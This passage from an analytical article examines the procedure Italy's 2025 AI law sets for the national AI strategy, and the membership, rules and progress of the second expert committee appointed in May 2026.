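### The procedure in Law 132/2025

The AI law of September 2025 gave the national strategy a fixed procedure. Under article 19:

- the Department prepares and updates the strategy;
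- the two national AI authorities, AgID and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN), must agree to it;
- the Department hears the industry minister on industrial policy and incentives, the university minister on higher education and research, and the defence minister on "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses;
- the interministerial committee approves the strategy at least every two years.

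The Department needs the two agencies' consent, but it only has to consult the three ministers and can disregard their views. The industry and university ministers can object again in the interministerial committee. The regions have no guaranteed role. Parliament does not vote on the strategy, but it receives a yearly report on how the government is carrying it out.

Article 19 does not mention experts either. Butti could lawfully have had civil servants write the next strategy, and whether to use an expert committee remains his choice. Parliament also did not adopt the first committee's proposal for a foundation. It gave the foundation's proposed tasks, coordinating and monitoring the strategy, to the Department, with AgID's help.

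The same law created two other bodies called *Comitato di coordinamento*, which are easy to confuse with Greco's committee. In one, ministers coordinate the direction of public and publicly funded organisations that work on AI. The other brings together the heads of AgID, ACN and the Department.

The interministerial committee discussed the two-year cycle and the yearly report in July 2025, before parliament passed the law. On 26 November, its ministers heard how the government was putting the law into practice, according to CITD (2025).

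### AgID as an authority

AgID only hosted the secretariat in 2023, but in 2025 it gained a formal say over the strategy. Article 20 of the AI law makes AgID responsible for promoting AI and names it Italy's notifying authority under the EU's AI Act. In that role it assesses, accredits and monitors the organisations that check whether AI systems comply with the rules. ACN has the powers to inspect and penalise, and is the contact point for the EU institutions.

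AgID could now formally block a national AI strategy, but it is unlikely to do so against Butti's wishes, given his powers over the agency. The need for ACN's consent is probably the more serious constraint, because the law treats cybersecurity as a separate political portfolio from digital innovation.

In June 2026 the cabinet gave preliminary approval to a decree on the authorities' powers and on AI in education (Consiglio dei Ministri, *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026*, 2026). According to the draft's technical report, *Bozza D.lgs. IA autorita formazione lavoro Relazione tecnica* (2026), the agencies are to manage with their existing staff and money. That may be difficult for AgID, which has to build an accreditation system alongside its older work for the public administration.

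The same draft would give the university ministry a larger role in training and research. Universities would teach AI skills to the public as well as to students, and the ministry would check each year how far degree courses include AI. Bosco (2026), in *IA, il governo affida a università e ricerca la regia della strategia*, describes this as a leading role in building the Italian AI system. Article 19 still leaves the drafting of the national strategy to the Department, so the headline is too strong in putting universities and research in charge of it.

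### The decree of 6 May 2026

Butti began assembling a second committee in February 2026. On the 16th he asked the industry and university ministers for one name each. He wrote to the defence minister only on 2 April, and the reply came on 5 May, the day before Butti signed the decree. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri does not explain the late request. Since the law names all three ministers, leaving out defence at first may have been an oversight.

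The industry ministry chose Giorgio Maria Tosi Beleffi, the university ministry chose Valentina Cardinale, and the defence ministry chose Barbara Caputo, a professor. Rosita D'Angiolella represents the legal department of the Prime Minister's office. The department has no role under article 19, but it would be useful to a committee working within new Italian and European AI laws.

The table compares the new decree with what AgID's acts and announcements show about the 2023 committee.

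| | 2023 committee | 2026 committee |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Undersecretary's general power to form advisory bodies | The same power, to carry out article 19 of Law 132/2025 |
| Members at the start | 13 | 13 |
| Ministry nominees | None announced | Industry, university and defence, plus the Prime Minister's legal department |
| Technical secretariat | At AgID, organised by its director general | At the Department, organised by its head |
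| Secrecy | Signed pledge for the secretariat; members' terms not public | Official secrecy for all; signed pledge for members and secretariat |
| Hearings | No published rules | Companies, researchers, local and other public bodies, trade associations, unions and employers |
| End date | None known; final document due 31 January 2024 | 31 January 2027, but the Undersecretary can reactivate it |

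The ministries now have a say from the first draft onwards, but their nominees hold only four of the thirteen seats, so Butti's other appointees can outnumber them. A seat on the committee also doesn't clearly satisfy the duty to hear the ministers, because Article 19 refers to the ministers themselves. The Department will presumably have to consult them again on the finished text.

AgID no longer runs the secretariat, and neither it nor ACN has a seat on the committee. Both send representatives to the secretariat, where they work with the Department's staff and other professionals whom Butti may choose. AgID has lost its part in organising the work but gained a formal power over the result. The change also puts the drafting in the office that the law makes responsible for the strategy.

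The secrecy rules are stricter, or at least more complete. Neither members nor anyone else who takes part in a meeting may disclose, through any channel, what the committee discusses or the results of its studies. This could make the hearings less useful to the public than the Chamber of Deputies' inquiry of 2023–2024, because an organisation that gives evidence may not be free to report the discussion. The secretariat will again write summary notes, now for "the political authorities concerned", a phrase broad enough to include the ministers who nominated members.

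The decree allows changes to the membership if a potential conflict of interest arises, an improvement on AgID's rules for the 2023 secretariat, which had no such clause. But the decree does not require members to declare their interests, so it is unclear how anyone would discover a conflict. Members again work without pay.

### Who returned and who left

Greco remains coordinator, and Benanti, Camisani Calzolari, Noci and Raffiotta also return from the first committee. The remaining newcomers are Andrea Lenzi, Andrea Orlandini, Rebecca Montanari of the University of Bologna, and Emilio Tosi, a lawyer who, like Raffiotta, teaches at Milano-Bicocca.

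Two seats seem to go to whoever holds a particular office. Orlandini is president of AIxIA, as Greco was in 2023, and Lenzi heads the CNR, as Carrozza did. Otherwise, turnover is high. Nine of the fourteen people AgID credited with the strategy in July 2024 are gone, including both members who worked abroad. Cucchiara, who had signed the appeal on generative models, is also gone, but so many others left that there is no reason to think she lost her place because of the appeal.

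The "spoils system" label fits the second committee even less well than the first, since the same undersecretary in the same government chose both. The four nominees took places that Butti could have given to former members, which partly explains the change. Four of the thirteen members are women, one more than at the start in 2023. Three of them are nominees, and Montanari is the only woman among the other nine members.

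The new list drew little public reaction. Days before the first meeting was announced, InsideOver's *Dati biometrici per la polizia e Palantir italiane* (2026) presented the committee as the first of several measures beginning to show what the centre-right meant by an AI "strategy". The quotation marks suggest some scepticism about the government's plans, but the teaser contains no objection to any member.

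### The work up to December 2026

Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported on 18 June 2026 that the committee had held its first meeting, with Butti present. Butti said he wanted a strategy that would turn the opportunities of the Italian law and the AI Act into development, trust and responsible innovation. This was a change of emphasis from 2023, when neither law existed. The members also have more time than the first committee, which had twelve weeks. Their end date is over seven months after the announcement of their first meeting.

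By early December 2026 the government had not announced a new national AI strategy. According to Adnkronos' *Innovazione, Butti* (2026), Butti praised the government's AI law and quantum computing strategy at an event in Naples on 24 October, without mentioning the update that Greco's committee was preparing. The speech was short, though, and the confidentiality rules would have discouraged him from giving details anyway.

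Other digital strategies have moved faster. Zazoom's *La nuova fase del cloud pubblico italiano Butti presenta la Strategia 2027-2029* (2026) reported on 17 November that the interministerial committee had approved one on cloud computing for 2027–2029. Italpress' *Intelligenza artificiale e lavoro, approvate la Strategia 2027-2029 e le Linee guida* (2026) reported on 6 December the approval of a strategy for AI at work covering the same three years. The AI at work strategy comes from an observatory that the AI law set up at the labour ministry, and it deals only with employment. It is separate from the text Greco's committee is working on, though the two are easy to confuse.

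Even if the experts finish by 31 January 2027, the Department must still take the text through the article 19 procedure. Another delay of almost six months, as in 2024, would push the new strategy into the summer of 2027, well after the period in the current strategy's title. This would not necessarily breach the law, because article 19 requires approval at least every two years but sets no date for the first approval. If the two years run from 10 October 2025, when the law took effect, ministers have until October 2027.
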